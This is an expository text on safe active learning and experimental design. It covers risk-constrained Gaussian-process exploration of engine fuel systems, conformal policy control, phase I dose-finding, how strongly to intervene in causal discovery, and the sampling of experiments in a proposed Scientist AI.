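The usual remedy keeps the score and restricts the candidates. Schreiter et al. (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, proposed it for machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines. The learner picks the input x that maximises

H[y | x, D], subject to P(x is safe | D) ≥ 1 − α.

Here α is the risk that the operator accepts for one query. The learner needs two models. The output model, a Gaussian process, predicts the quantity of interest and supplies the entropy, while the safety model predicts whether an input is safe. Schreiter et al. derived an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested the method on the task of holding up an inverted pendulum.

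The safety model can learn from labels ("safe" or "unsafe") or from a measured margin, such as the distance between the current pressure and the limit. A margin is usually more helpful because it shrinks as the limit gets closer, which gives a warning before anything breaks. Labels collected deep inside the safe region are all "safe", so they don't show where the region ends.

The safety model also needs a default for untried settings. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024; a corrected version of a 2018 paper) gives the margin a prior mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, where anything below zero is unsafe. A setting far from all data therefore has a 2.3% chance of being safe, and the learner avoids it.

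### How the permitted region grows

A small example with this prior shows how the learner extends its reach. One dial controls the pressure, and the unit of distance along the dial is one length-scale of the safety model. The operator knows one safe setting, at 0, where the margin is exactly 1. At a distance d from it, the safety model predicts a margin of

−2 + 3e^(−d²/2), with a standard deviation of √(1 − e^(−d²)).

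If the operator requires a 95% probability of safety, the predicted margin must be at least 1.645 standard deviations above zero. The margin meets this requirement up to d = 0.45. The output model's uncertainty also grows with distance, so the learner queries at 0.45, the farthest setting it is allowed to use.

If the learner measures a margin of 1 again at 0.45, the permitted region extends to about 0.92, but if the margin has dropped to 0.3, the region extends only to about 0.56. The learner therefore moves quickly where the margin is steady and slowly where it is shrinking. With α = 0 it could never move, and Zimmer and colleagues likewise note that a learner that must be 100% safe never leaves its initial area.

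Each step is proportional to the estimated length-scale. If the estimate is twice the true value, the learner's first step takes it to about 0.9 instead of 0.45. The learner calculates a 5% risk there, but the actual risk is about 50%.

### Tests on a car's fuel system

In a high-pressure fuel system, a pump forces petrol into a rail, from which injectors spray it into the cylinders. The learner controls the engine speed and the amount of fuel per pump stroke, and it has to predict the pressure in the rail. In *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System*, Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues adapted Schreiter et al.'s method to this system and ran the method's first test on a real machine.

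Schillinger and colleagues began with a simulation, which shows how much the results depend on the length-scales. In three variants, the learner estimated the length-scales once, from a few initial points in a region that an expert had marked as safe. In a fourth, it started without such points and kept re-estimating the length-scales as data arrived. To prevent overconfidence, they capped the safety model's length-scales at a quarter of the input range until the learner had ten points, and at half of the range until it had 20. Each run had 25 measurements, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

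| Initial points for estimating the length-scales | Unsafe measurements | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.7 | 0.590 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.134 |
| None (capped and re-estimated) | 0.8 | 0.039 |

With five initial points, more than half of the measurements were unsafe, even though the learner always satisfied its safety constraint. With 20, almost all measurements were safe, but too few remained to explore the rest of the range. The learners with fixed length-scales also tended to jump far outside the initial region with the first points they selected themselves. This worked well with 12 or 20 initial points because the initial region happened to be representative.

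Schillinger and colleagues used the capped version on the road car, which had a 1.4-litre engine. Two runs produced one unsafe measurement in total, and it was close to the limit. After 25 measurements, the prediction error was 0.70, compared with 0.62 for a grid-like design with points spread evenly over the range. The method didn't give a more accurate model, but it took the pressure limit into account, which the evenly spread design doesn't do.

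An engine cannot jump from one setting to another, so the route to a query also matters. Schillinger and colleagues returned the car to a known safe setting between measurements and checked the predicted safety at several points along each route. Zimmer and colleagues made the route the query. Their learner plans short ramps, along which the inputs change steadily, and permits a ramp if the probability that five points on it are all safe is above 1 − α. It then chooses the permitted ramp for which the covariance matrix of the five predicted outputs has the largest determinant. This determinant is closely related to the EIG.

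Zimmer and colleagues tried this on a fuel rail with a limit of 18 megapascals, about 180 times atmospheric pressure. An expert chose a safe point, and the learner started with 25 ramps near that point, then planned 250 more. They report that the learner reduced the prediction error and mapped the safe region faster than random ramps that passed the same safety check. When they removed the safety constraint in a simulated system, more than 40% of the ramps were unsafe.

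Their main comparison on the fuel rail was lenient, though. They set α to at least 0.5, so a ramp could pass with a predicted risk of nearly 50%. They could probably accept that much risk because the system interrupts any ramp that exceeds the pressure limit.

Schillinger's dissertation describes further safeguards for a ramp-planning learner that he ran on a real fuel system. One process plans the next ramp while another supervises the current one and, if it violates a limit, drives the engine to a safe point. Before accepting a ramp, the planner checks the quickest way back from its endpoint. With these measures, the engine's safety doesn't depend on the statistical model alone.

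More recent work on engines keeps the same basic rule. *Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2025) rejects any fuel setting with more than a 5% predicted chance of violating at least one of four constraints. It combines the four risks as if they were independent, so four risks of 1.3% each slightly exceed the limit. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (2025) trains a neural network on simulated functions in advance so that it can choose queries quickly. In one test on recorded engine data, with exhaust temperature as the constraint, the learner starts from a central box that covers 0.8% of the input range.

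### Why the queries gather at the edge

A constraint usually moves the learner's choice from the end of the range to the edge of the permitted region, because its uncertainty still increases towards the settings it hasn't tried. In the example with the dial, every setting between 0 and 0.45 was permitted and nearly all of them carried a risk well below 5%, but the learner chose the one with a risk of exactly 5%.

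The safety model has the least evidence at the edge of the permitted region. All of its readings come from one side of the edge, so its prediction there is an extrapolation that relies heavily on the length-scale. The model can be accurate on average over the permitted region and still be badly wrong where the learner uses it.

Selecting settings by their estimated risk makes this worse. A hundred settings just outside the safe region might each have a true risk of 10%, while the safety model's estimates for them range from 2% to 50%. If the limit is 5%, the learner admits only the settings whose risk the model underestimated. These settings also rank high as queries because they are far from the data.

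A simulated or physical process can also overshoot. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), the learner explores a system of connected water tanks whose levels must stay between 45% and 87%. Without a safety layer, it set a target of 45.2% for the third tank, which was within the limits, but the level dipped to 44.8% on the way there. With the safety layer, it had no violations in five rounds, which lasted about 2,000 seconds. Five clean rounds are weak evidence about rare failures, because even a learner that violated the limits in 45% of rounds would have five clean rounds one time in twenty.

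Engineers who estimate how likely a structure is to fail want to know exactly where failure begins, so sampling near that boundary is useful to them. *Failure-averse Active Learning for Physics-constrained Systems* notes that common scores for this purpose lead to such sampling. This is harmless in a simulation. On real equipment, the operator can set the official limit well below the point where anything breaks, so that a small violation does little damage. Schillinger and colleagues could tolerate their one unsafe measurement for this reason.

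### What the probabilistic guarantees assume

If 250 queries each carry the full 5% risk allowed, they will produce about 12 violations on average. Zimmer and colleagues therefore set the risk allowed per query to α = δ/N, where δ is the total acceptable risk and N is the number of planned queries. The probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the N individual probabilities, which is at most N × δ/N = δ. For a total risk of 5% over 250 ramps, α has to be 0.0002, thousands of times smaller than the value in their fuel-rail comparison.

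The theorem assumes that the initial data are already good enough to make the safety model's uncertainty estimates correct, meaning that the true margin falls within any given number of standard deviations of the prediction as often as a normal distribution implies. This is a strong assumption when α is tiny. A risk of 0.02% corresponds to a predicted margin 3.5 standard deviations above zero, and hardly anyone has enough data to check a model that far out. If the errors followed a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance, the actual risk would be 0.3%, fifteen times as high.

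Risks this small are hard even to calculate. Schillinger estimates a ramp's safety from about 10,000 random draws from the safety model. A ramp with a risk of 0.0002 would fail in about two of them, so chance could easily double the estimated risk or reduce it to zero.

The theorem also covers only the points that the learner checks on each ramp, not the stretches between them. A second result in the same paper shows that the learner's uncertainty within the permitted region shrinks over time, but it doesn't guarantee that this region will ever cover all the safe settings. If a dangerous strip separates two safe areas, a cautious learner may never cross it.

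Nothing in the formulas indicates when the assumption about the safety model fails. The learner with five initial points had the same kind of constraint as the others, and 14.7 of its 25 measurements were unsafe. The remedies for a misspecified output model don't solve this, because the safety model can be wrong independently of the output model.

### A guarantee that needs no correct safety model

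Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) avoid the safety model in *Conformal Policy Control*. They start with a safe policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability and whose average risk is known to be acceptable. The learner also has an optimised policy, which favours informative or rewarding actions and may be dangerous. Their method combines the two by capping each action's optimised probability at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

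In the following invented example, the operator accepts violations in 20% of queries. The largest β that meets this is about 4.3.

| Setting | Chance of violation | Safe policy | Optimised policy | Blended policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0% | 70% | 10% | 16% |
| High | 5% | 25% | 30% | 49% |
| Extreme | 50% | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| Average risk | | 4% | 32% | 20% |

The learner doesn't know the chances of violation, so it estimates each blend's risk from records of the safe policy, weighting each record by how likely the blend is to choose that action relative to the safe policy. It raises β step by step and stops before the estimated risk, plus an allowance for one worst-case outcome, exceeds the tolerance. If the learner simply picked the largest β that looks safe, it would tend to choose one whose risk it had underestimated. The guarantee accounts for this bias because the learner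 calibrates the choice of β itself.

Prinster and colleagues proved that the average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where α is now the tolerated average loss, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much β would change if one calibration record were replaced by another. The proof requires exact weights for the records. These take too much computation, so the experiments use approximations.

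They tested the method on active learning with three datasets, covering robot arms, aerofoils and health care use. They defined artificial constraints that were likely to allow typical records but not unusual ones, and they point out that uncertainty-based selection tends to choose unusual records. Their method kept the violation rate at the 20% target while the prediction error fell, in some cases below the error without the constraint. In another experiment, which searched for better molecular sequences, over 80% of the proposals were soon infeasible when the method was not used. A loose limit, above 60%, slightly improved the results, probably because the learner wasted fewer trials.

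This is the strongest of the recent results because it doesn't require choosing the right model class. But a violation in these tests meant an unusable record or sequence, and nobody would run an engine or a clinical trial with a 20% failure rate. The guarantee also holds only on average. In the example above, the blended policy chooses the extreme setting about a third of the time, and half of those queries fail. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that an average is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular case, and that the method may need recalibration if conditions change.

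The extreme setting causes trouble here too, because only about five of the 100 records of the safe policy in the example come from it. The learner gives each of those records a weight of seven when it estimates the risk of the blend, so those five outcomes largely determine how often it will choose the extreme setting.

### Doses that reveal the most

Similar methods apply to medical treatment. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) tested one on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. The method searches safely for the best setting rather than the best model.

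The problem is more acute in drug trials. A phase I trial is the first test of a new drug in people. In cancer research, these trials typically have 12 to 40 patients and aim to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the dose at which severe side effects occur with a chosen probability. Doctors set that probability fairly high if the side effects are reversible and low if they are life-threatening.

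If a drug causes a severe reaction with probability p, and the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal (dose − 200)/40, with the dose in milligrams, then half of patients react at 200 mg and the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) for a 20% risk is 145 mg. A D-optimal design, which estimates the two constants of this curve as precisely as possible, gives half of the patients 138 mg and the other half 262 mg, a dose at which 82% have a severe reaction.

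These doses balance two effects. Doses that are far apart give a better estimate of the curve's steepness, just as the ends of the range do for a straight line. But when almost every patient reacts, one more reaction adds very little information. The yes-or-no outcome therefore keeps the design from calling for ever higher doses, although most patients at the top dose still suffer severe side effects. The design also depends on a guess about the curve. A planner who believes that it rises half as steeply as it really does would choose an upper dose of 323 mg, at which 96% of patients would react.

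In *Bayesian Optimal Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials*, Haines, Perevozskaya and Rosenberger (2003) dealt with both problems by averaging over a prior distribution for the curve instead of relying on a single guess, and by adding a constraint that keeps the probability of exceeding a maximum acceptable dose low. They considered D-optimal designs and c-optimal designs, the latter of which minimise the variance of one chosen quantity, here the MTD. They also extended the approach to trials that adapt the dose as results arrive.

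The table shows the effect of such a limit for the invented drug. To keep the arithmetic simple, the doses were chosen as if the curve were already known. The second design allows no dose above 145 mg.

| Design for 24 patients | Doses | Expected severe reactions | Standard error of the MTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 12 at 138 mg, 12 at 262 mg | 12.0 | 29 mg |
| D-optimal with a limit | 12 at 60 mg, 12 at 145 mg | 2.7 | 29 mg |
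| c-optimal for the MTD | 24 at 145 mg | 4.8 | 20 mg |

The limited design needs about three times as many patients as the unlimited one to estimate both constants of the curve equally well. Yet it estimates the MTD just as precisely, with less than a quarter of the severe reactions. The high doses mostly provide information about the upper part of the curve, above the doses doctors intend to use. Choosing the right target removes much of the need for a safety limit, as it did with EPIG and very large pools. The c-optimal design has no high doses, but the planner would have to know the MTD already to use it, and its single dose provides no information about the curve's steepness.

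In the design with a dose limit, the upper dose is exactly at that limit. As with the engines, the constraint moved the extreme input to the edge of the allowed region.

In a real trial, that edge depends on what the doctors have learned so far. Suppose they describe the MTD by a normal distribution with a mean of 145 mg and a standard deviation of 30 mg, and they allow at most a 5% chance that a dose exceeds it. The highest permitted dose is then 96 mg. If early results reduce the standard deviation to 15 mg without changing the mean, the limit rises to 120 mg. But if the assumed curve has made the doctors overconfident and the true MTD is 100 mg, a dose of 120 mg will cause severe reactions in 29% of patients instead of 20%.

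Small trials can't easily detect such an error. If three patients receive a new top dose and none has a severe reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 63% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Even after twelve patients without a severe reaction, it could be 22%. The doctors therefore have to rely on the shape of the curve, which is tested on the patients who receive the top dose.

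A doctor can't simply stay well away from the limit, as an engine tester can, because cancer patients in these trials hope for some benefit and a dose that is too low may do nothing for them. Escalation with overdose control, which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed in 1998, therefore approaches the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) deliberately while limiting the expected share of patients who receive an overdose.

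### A menu without dangerous items

The robot scientist that composed growth media for yeast needed no such limit. Its task in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) was to work out what each gene does in the pathway yeast uses to make certain amino acids. The robot chose a growth medium and a strain that lacked a gene, observed whether the yeast grew, and discarded the hypotheses inconsistent with the result.

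The robot chose experiments by expected cost, which accounts for both an experiment's price and how much its result is likely to narrow the list of hypotheses. Besides the hundredfold saving over random choice, this method cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and it was competitive with people. Choosing the cheapest experiment often costs more overall because each result rules out too few hypotheses. With 64 equally likely hypotheses, £1 tests that each check a single hypothesis would cost about £32 on average, while £2 tests that each rule out half of those remaining would cost £12.

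Seeking out uncertainty did no damage here because none of the available experiments was dangerous. The robot chose among combinations of strains and nutrients, with no pressure or dose to increase. The most informative experiment was the one that split the hypotheses most evenly, and it could yield at most 1 bit. At worst, the robot wasted some yeast. The problems were also easy, as Ross King, one of the developers, acknowledged in innovations-report's *World’s first “robot scientist” proves a major success in the lab* (2004), and people supervised the work.

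An engineer could include harm in the cost of an experiment in the same way. A 1% chance of wrecking a £50,000 engine would add £500 to the cost of a query, and a 4% chance would add £2,000. A 5% limit on risk would allow both queries equally, so a learner that includes the expected damage in its costs has more reason to avoid queries near the limit. It would still need a safety model to distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% risk, and a trial's doctors would have to put a price on a patient's severe reaction.

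## Choosing how strongly to push a variable to find its effects

The robot scientist could not choose how strongly to intervene, because each of its yeast strains either had a gene or lacked it. In most experiments on causes, though, the researcher can vary the strength of the intervention. A researcher who suspects that a hormone affects growth has to choose a dose as well as a hormone. The notation for such an intervention is do(X = a), where a is the value the experimenter gives to X.

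Researchers have tended to study either which variable to change or what value to set it to, rather than both together. According to *From Observation to Orientation* (2025), statisticians have usually studied how to assign the levels of treatments already selected. Researchers in causal discovery, who try to work out which variables affect which, have mostly studied where to intervene. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) notes that only some causal discovery methods also choose the value.

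### Two theories and one push

An invented example shows why the value chosen for X matters. Two theories are equally likely, so the learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which is true. Under theory 1, X causes Y, and setting X to a gives Y a mean of a. Under theory 2, X has no effect on Y, and the mean of Y stays at 0. The noise in Y has variance 1 under both theories.

After a reading y, the odds in favour of theory 1 are e^(ay − a²/2) to 1. The expected information gain (EIG) is 1 bit minus the entropy that remains on average after the reading. At a = 2, a reading of 2 gives odds of 7.4 to 1, but a reading of 1, halfway between the two predictions, leaves the theories equally likely. At a = 6, a halfway reading is three standard deviations from both predictions, so ambiguous results are rare.

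| Push a | Does X affect Y? (size of effect known) | Does X affect Y? (size unknown) | How large is the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 bit | 0.17 bit | 1.16 bits |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 2.04 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 6.64 |

The first column shows the results for the example just described. In the second, theory 1 is vaguer: X affects Y, but the effect per unit of X comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the last column, the learner already knows that X affects Y and wants to measure the effect per unit, which is the same problem as finding the stiffness of a spring.

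As with MacKay's model-comparison criterion, the information about which of the two theories is right can't exceed 1 bit, whereas the information about the size of the effect has no limit. With more theories, the maximum is higher but still finite. For example, four variables allow 543 causal graphs (diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no loops), so a learner that starts with no preference among them can gain at most 9.1 bits about which one is right.

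The strongest push still gives the most information in every column, but in the first column a push of 10 gives only 0.0001 bit more than a push of 8.

### What a small cost changes

That margin is so small that even a slight preference for weaker pushes would reverse it. Suppose the learner subtracts a fixed penalty from the EIG for each unit of push.

| Cost per unit of push | Best push for telling the two theories apart | Best push for measuring the size |
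|---|---|---|
| 0.05 bit | 4.7 | 29 |
| 0.01 bit | 5.9 | 144 |
| 0.001 bit | 7.3 | 1,443 |

When the learner is testing theories, the exact penalty for pushing harder hardly matters. Making it 50 times smaller raises the best push only from 4.7 to 7.3, even if the equipment would allow a push of a million. But when the learner is measuring the size of an effect, the best push is almost inversely proportional to the penalty, so a penalty that is too small does little to prevent extreme pushes.

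The first of these results assumes that theory 1 specifies the size of the effect. If the effect might be only a tenth as large, the learner needs a push of 40 to get the 0.91 bit that a push of 4 gave before. A theory that specifies only that X has some effect on Y is even harder to test, as the second column of the first table shows.

Repeating a gentle push is an alternative to using a strong one. When theory 1 fixes the size of the effect, n readings at a push of a give exactly as much information as one reading at a push of a√n. Four readings at a push of 2 therefore give 0.91 bit, the same as one reading at a push of 4.

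### Searching over variables and values

In larger systems, the learner has to consider many possible causal graphs and many variables it could set. In *Interventions, Where and How?*, Tigas, Annadani and colleagues (2022) developed a method that chooses both the variable and the value to set it to. They point out that most earlier methods fixed the value at an arbitrary number such as zero.

Their learner starts from passive observations, which often can't show which of two variables causes the other because both directions may fit the data equally well. The learner therefore samples complete causal models from its posterior. Each model has a graph and functions that compute every variable from its direct causes plus noise. To score an intervention, the learner simulates it in each model and calculates BALD from the simulated outcomes.

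For each variable, the learner then searches for the value with the highest score. Because each score takes a lot of computation, the learner fits a Gaussian process to the scores it has calculated so far. It next tries the value where the predicted score plus a multiple of the prediction's uncertainty is highest. The search covers a fixed range from −k to k. Tigas and colleagues suggest choosing the range to suit the application, for example to keep doses within limits.

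They tested the method on simulated systems of 20 and 50 variables, with one arrow per variable on average, linear or nonlinear functions, and a noise variance of 0.1. The learner performed ten batches of ten interventions, and most results are averages over 100 runs. The main measure was how often the inferred graphs would lead to wrong conclusions about the effects of interventions.

On the nonlinear systems with 50 variables, the full method beat random choice of variables and an earlier method, active intervention targeting. But the earlier method came close once Tigas and colleagues gave it their ways of choosing values and filling a batch. Performing the single best intervention ten times did much worse than performing a varied batch. The exact score for choosing a variable therefore seems to matter less than the values and the variety within a batch.

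Tigas and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing the value, while scoring the variables the same way each time. Searching for the best value worked best, fixing the value at zero came second, and drawing values from the observed data came last. They suspect that drawing from the data did worst because the models already agree about values that occur often. This can't be the whole explanation, since zero is probably a common value for many of these variables too.

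The paper doesn't report the size of k or the values the learner chose, so we can't tell whether those values clustered at the ends of the range. There is some reason to expect that they did, because the score covers the functions as well as the graph, and information about functions can grow without limit. In the two-theory example with an effect of unknown size, if the score counts information about both whether X affects Y and how strongly, a push of 10 would yield 2.3 bits and a push of 100 would yield 4.2 bits. Nonlinear functions can behave differently, though.

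### When the best value lies inside the range

A related method scores interventions only by what they reveal about the graph. Von Kügelgen, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Optimal experimental design via Bayesian optimization* for variables with smooth nonlinear relationships, which they model with Gaussian processes. Their first prototype used two variables, X with a standard normal distribution and Y equal to 2 tanh(X) plus a little noise. The tanh curve rises steeply around zero and then levels off. The prototype did not yet search for good intervention values, but after ten interventions at random values it gave the correct graph a probability above 99%.

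Kienle's master's thesis, *Active Bayesian Causal Discovery for Gaussian Process Networks* (2022), reports the first results that include the search. The learner started with five passive observations of the same curve and considered three theories: X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither. In typical runs it set X to between about 0.9 and 1.6, values that X often takes anyway. It kept returning to the same small region, where it already had data and the fitted curve was bending. The score had a single peak there, well inside the permitted range.

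The way a Gaussian process extrapolates can explain this. Suppose that Y has averaged 2 when X was near 1.5. If X causes Y, setting X to 1.5 should again give Y a mean of 2, and if Y causes X, the mean of Y should stay at its usual value of, say, 0. With a noise variance of 1, one reading provides 0.49 bit of information about which theory is right, as in the example above. Far from all the data, the Gaussian process no longer predicts any particular effect. If it predicts only that the mean of Y lies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a reading there provides just 0.04 bit, however strong the push. A straight-line model would extrapolate the effect to 20 at X = 15, which would favor the strong push.

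The Gaussian process sent the learner to remote inputs in the cases of sensors and large pools, where the goal was to learn the function and remote inputs revealed the most about it. Here it keeps the learner close to its data because the goal is to test a theory, which is easiest where the theory makes a definite prediction.

With five interventions chosen by the search, the correct graph had an average probability of 0.993, about the same as with ten random interventions that alternated between the two variables. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of the search, because the learner with random interventions had only two theories to choose between. Kienle also checked how well the learner had learned the curve. The true curve often lay outside the error bars in the bending region where the learner had not intervened, so the values that were best for finding an arrow's direction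 were poor for measuring the effect.

The method did poorly when the two variables were unrelated. After five interventions, the correct theory had an average probability of only 0.23, down from one third before any data. A flexible theory such as "X has some smooth effect on Y" also allows effects close to zero, so readings that show no effect are only weak evidence against it.

### Asking about one effect

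An experimenter may not need to learn the whole graph or every function. *Active Bayesian Causal Inference* (Toth, Lorch and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the experimenter first states a question, then chooses the variable and value expected to reveal the most about the answer. The question can be about the graph, the complete causal model, or the effect of one variable on another over a chosen range of values.

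Toth and colleagues first tested the learner on simulated systems of 20 variables, starting with 50 passive observations. The learner identified the graph fastest when it scored interventions by the graph. Random choice did surprisingly well, as long as it also drew the value at random between −7 and 7 instead of fixing it at zero. Scoring by the complete model was only marginally better than random choice at predicting the effects of interventions. However, they drew the test interventions from the same range, which favours a method that spreads its own interventions evenly across it.

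The second test was to estimate the effect of one variable on another for values between 2 and 5. Scoring interventions by what they would reveal about this effect did significantly better than all the alternatives, and scoring them by what they would reveal about the complete model came second. When the experimenter couldn't set the causal variable directly and had to learn its effect by setting other variables, scoring by the effect was clearly best from about the tenth experiment on. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) extends designing for a stated question to whole sequences of interventions.

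Specifying which effects matter focuses causal experiments on those effects, much as EPIG focuses data collection on the predictions that matter, and it has the same weakness. If the learner's model is a straight line, a push of 100 is still the best way to learn about effects between 2 and 5. Methods that take the graph as known and learn only the functions share this weakness. *Probabilistic Active Learning of Functions in Structural Causal Models*, by Rubenstein, Tolstikhin and colleagues, derives one such method. How far such a learner pushes depends on how confidently its model extrapolates.

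### Knocking out genes

Biologists often can't finely control the value they set a variable to. A gene knockout removes a gene's activity completely. *From Observation to Orientation* gives it as an example of a perfect intervention, which fixes a variable and cuts off the influence of its normal causes. Because a gene can't have less than zero activity, a knockout is an extreme input whichever gene the acquisition function picks.

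Tigas and colleagues tested their method on simulated gene networks from the bacterium E. coli and from yeast, using 10 or 50 genes. Every intervention set a gene to zero, so the learner chose only which gene to knock out. Zero was an arbitrary value in the artificial systems, but here it was the bottom of the range. With 50 genes, the method did better overall than random choice and active intervention targeting. However, random choice remained competitive, and the advantage was significant only on some networks, including the two from E. coli. Each result comes from six runs.

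Reducing a gene's activity is gentler than knocking the gene out. Suppose a gene normally has an activity of 10, and one theory says that each unit adds 0.2 to the activity of a second gene, which the biologist measures with a noise variance of 1. Under this theory, a knockout would lower the second gene's activity by 2, and one reading would provide 0.49 bit about whether the theory is right. Halving the first gene's activity would lower the second's by 1, and one reading would provide 0.16 bit. Four readings at half activity provide as much information as one reading after a knockout. If the cell can't survive without the gene, partial reduction may be the only way to get a reading.

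*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) applies the same information measure to questions for experts. The learner picks a pair of variables, asks an expert how they are related, and treats the answer as a noisy observation of the graph. These questions have no strength to set, so the learner cannot choose an extreme value. The paper describes questions and interventions as complementary but does not compare them directly, because that would require measuring the expert's time and the cost of an experiment on the same scale.

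### When a strong push changes the mechanism

All the methods for choosing interventions assume that setting one variable doesn't change the rules that determine the others. Tigas and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of a causal model. A strong push can violate it. For example, moderate warmth speeds up an enzyme but strong heat destroys it, so the effect measured in a high-temperature experiment differs from what a degree of warming normally does.

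Suppose theory 2 is correct at ordinary values of X, where X has no effect on Y. Above X = 5, however, X damages the cells, which raises Y to about 4. Unaware of this, the learner sets X to 6, where theory 1 predicts a reading of 6 and theory 2 predicts 0, and observes 4. The odds are now 403 to 1 in favour of theory 1, which is wrong for every ordinary value of X. Three readings at X = 2 that averaged 0 would instead have given odds of 403 to 1 in favour of theory 2. Yet the EIG is higher for the single reading at X = 6, at 0.99 bit against 0.85 for the three readings at X = 2.

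A result can also fail to carry over to smaller values of X even when the mechanism stays the same. On von Kügelgen and colleagues' curve, Y rises by about 2 for each unit of X near zero but is almost flat beyond 3. An experimenter who raises X from zero to 6, sees Y rise by 2 and divides by 6 would report an effect of 0.33 per unit, a sixth of the effect near zero.

Toth and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their tests, which covered only interventions that fix a variable at a constant. Softer interventions, which alter how a variable responds to its causes without replacing them, are more plausible in some applications. Simulations can't show how serious the problem is, because in a simulator a strong push changes only what the programmed equations allow. A safety limit like those used for engines and drug doses would rule out the strongest pushes, but a safe value can still be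 far from ordinary conditions.

Penalizing larger pushes would help in the example. With a penalty of 0.05 bit per unit, the learner would choose a push of 4.7, just below where the damage begins. That is partly luck, since the penalty contains no information about where the mechanism changes.

Adding a third theory is more reliable. Under theory 3, X has no effect up to a value of 5 and the same effect as in theory 1 above that. If all three theories are equally likely, the learner starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. A push of 6 can't distinguish theory 1 from theory 3, and a push of 4 can't distinguish theory 2 from theory 3, so each gives at most 0.92 bit of information. After a strong push that appears to show an effect, the most informative next experiment is a push of 5, the strongest that still separates the two remaining theories. Without theory 3, the learner would treat the question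 as settled after the first reading.

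## Experiments proposed by a Scientist AI

The learner that pushed X too hard drew the wrong conclusion because nobody had given it a third theory to consider. A Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose as an AI that explains and predicts without goals of its own, would write its own theories. They originally wanted it to suggest experiments too. A sensor planner is limited to one building and an engine tester to a range of speeds, but a system that could propose any describable experiment would have no such limits unless people set them.

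### The research cycle in the 2025 proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the observed data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so shorter theories start with an advantage.

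The research cycle has four steps:

1. The system forms a posterior over theories from the data so far.
2. A generator samples experiments, with a probability that rises with the expected information gain (EIG) about the theories.
3. A guardrail rejects experiments that are dangerous or unethical.
4. People carry out or simulate the remaining experiments and add the results to the data.

Bengio and colleagues use this cycle to argue that scientific research does not need an AI agent that acts in the world. They expect that a system specialised in one field would often be enough.

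Nobody can list every possible experiment, so the generator is a neural network trained as a GFlowNet, a method for building objects piece by piece so that high-scoring ones come up more often. Training it takes the EIG of a great many candidates. A second network estimates these values, and it learns from simulated examples. For each example, the system samples an experiment, then a theory from the posterior, then an outcome from that theory's predictions. The network's target is

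log₂ [p(outcome | theory, experiment) / p(outcome | experiment)].

For input B from the comparison of noise and ignorance, a sampled theory that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 produces a target of log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bit for a "yes" and −2.32 bits for a "no". The average is 0.53 bit, the same EIG as before. The network learns this average without updating the posterior. But if most of an experiment's information comes from a rare outcome, the network needs many examples to estimate the EIG well.

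### Sampling instead of maximising

Every learner described so far that ranks its queries chooses the highest-scoring one. The Scientist AI's generator samples queries instead, which weakens the tendency to choose extreme inputs, though how much depends on the details.

Suppose there are 100 candidate experiments, 90 ordinary and 10 extreme. If the goal is to measure a constant, such as the spring's stiffness, an ordinary experiment might be worth 1 bit and an extreme one 3.3 bits, roughly the values for loads of 1.7 and 10. If the goal is to decide between two theories, the EIG cannot exceed 1 bit, and an ordinary experiment might be worth 0.91 bits and an extreme one 1.00, as for pushes of 4 and 10.

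| Way of choosing | Chance of an extreme experiment, measuring a constant | Chance of an extreme experiment, comparing two theories |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 10% |
| In proportion to the EIG | 27% | 11% |
| In proportion to its fourth power | 93% | 14% |
| Highest EIG | 100% | 100% |

The 2025 proposal specifies only that the probability of choosing an experiment should increase with its information gain, which fits both the second and the third row. Raising a score to a power is a common way to make a generator concentrate on the best candidates. When the goal is to measure a constant, this would bring back most of the pull toward extreme inputs.

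Which column applies also depends on what counts as a theory. If theories that differ only in the value of a constant count as separate, the information gain has no upper limit and the first column applies. This case seems more likely, because Bengio and colleagues allow theories that contain numerical formulas.

Even proportional sampling only delays the first extreme experiment. If the scores stay the same and each draw has a 27% chance of selecting an extreme experiment, there is a 96% chance of selecting at least one in ten draws.

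The example also assumes that a tenth of the candidates are extreme, but a real generator doesn't draw from a fixed list. Suppose it can sample any load on the spring from 0 to 1,000, and does so in proportion to the EIG. The average load is then 542, and only 0.25% of the draws are 10 or less. Because the EIG grows slowly at large loads, the generator samples almost evenly over the range, most of which consists of large loads. Doubling the limit would roughly double the average. A generator working on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 would still sample a load above 100 about 55% of the time.

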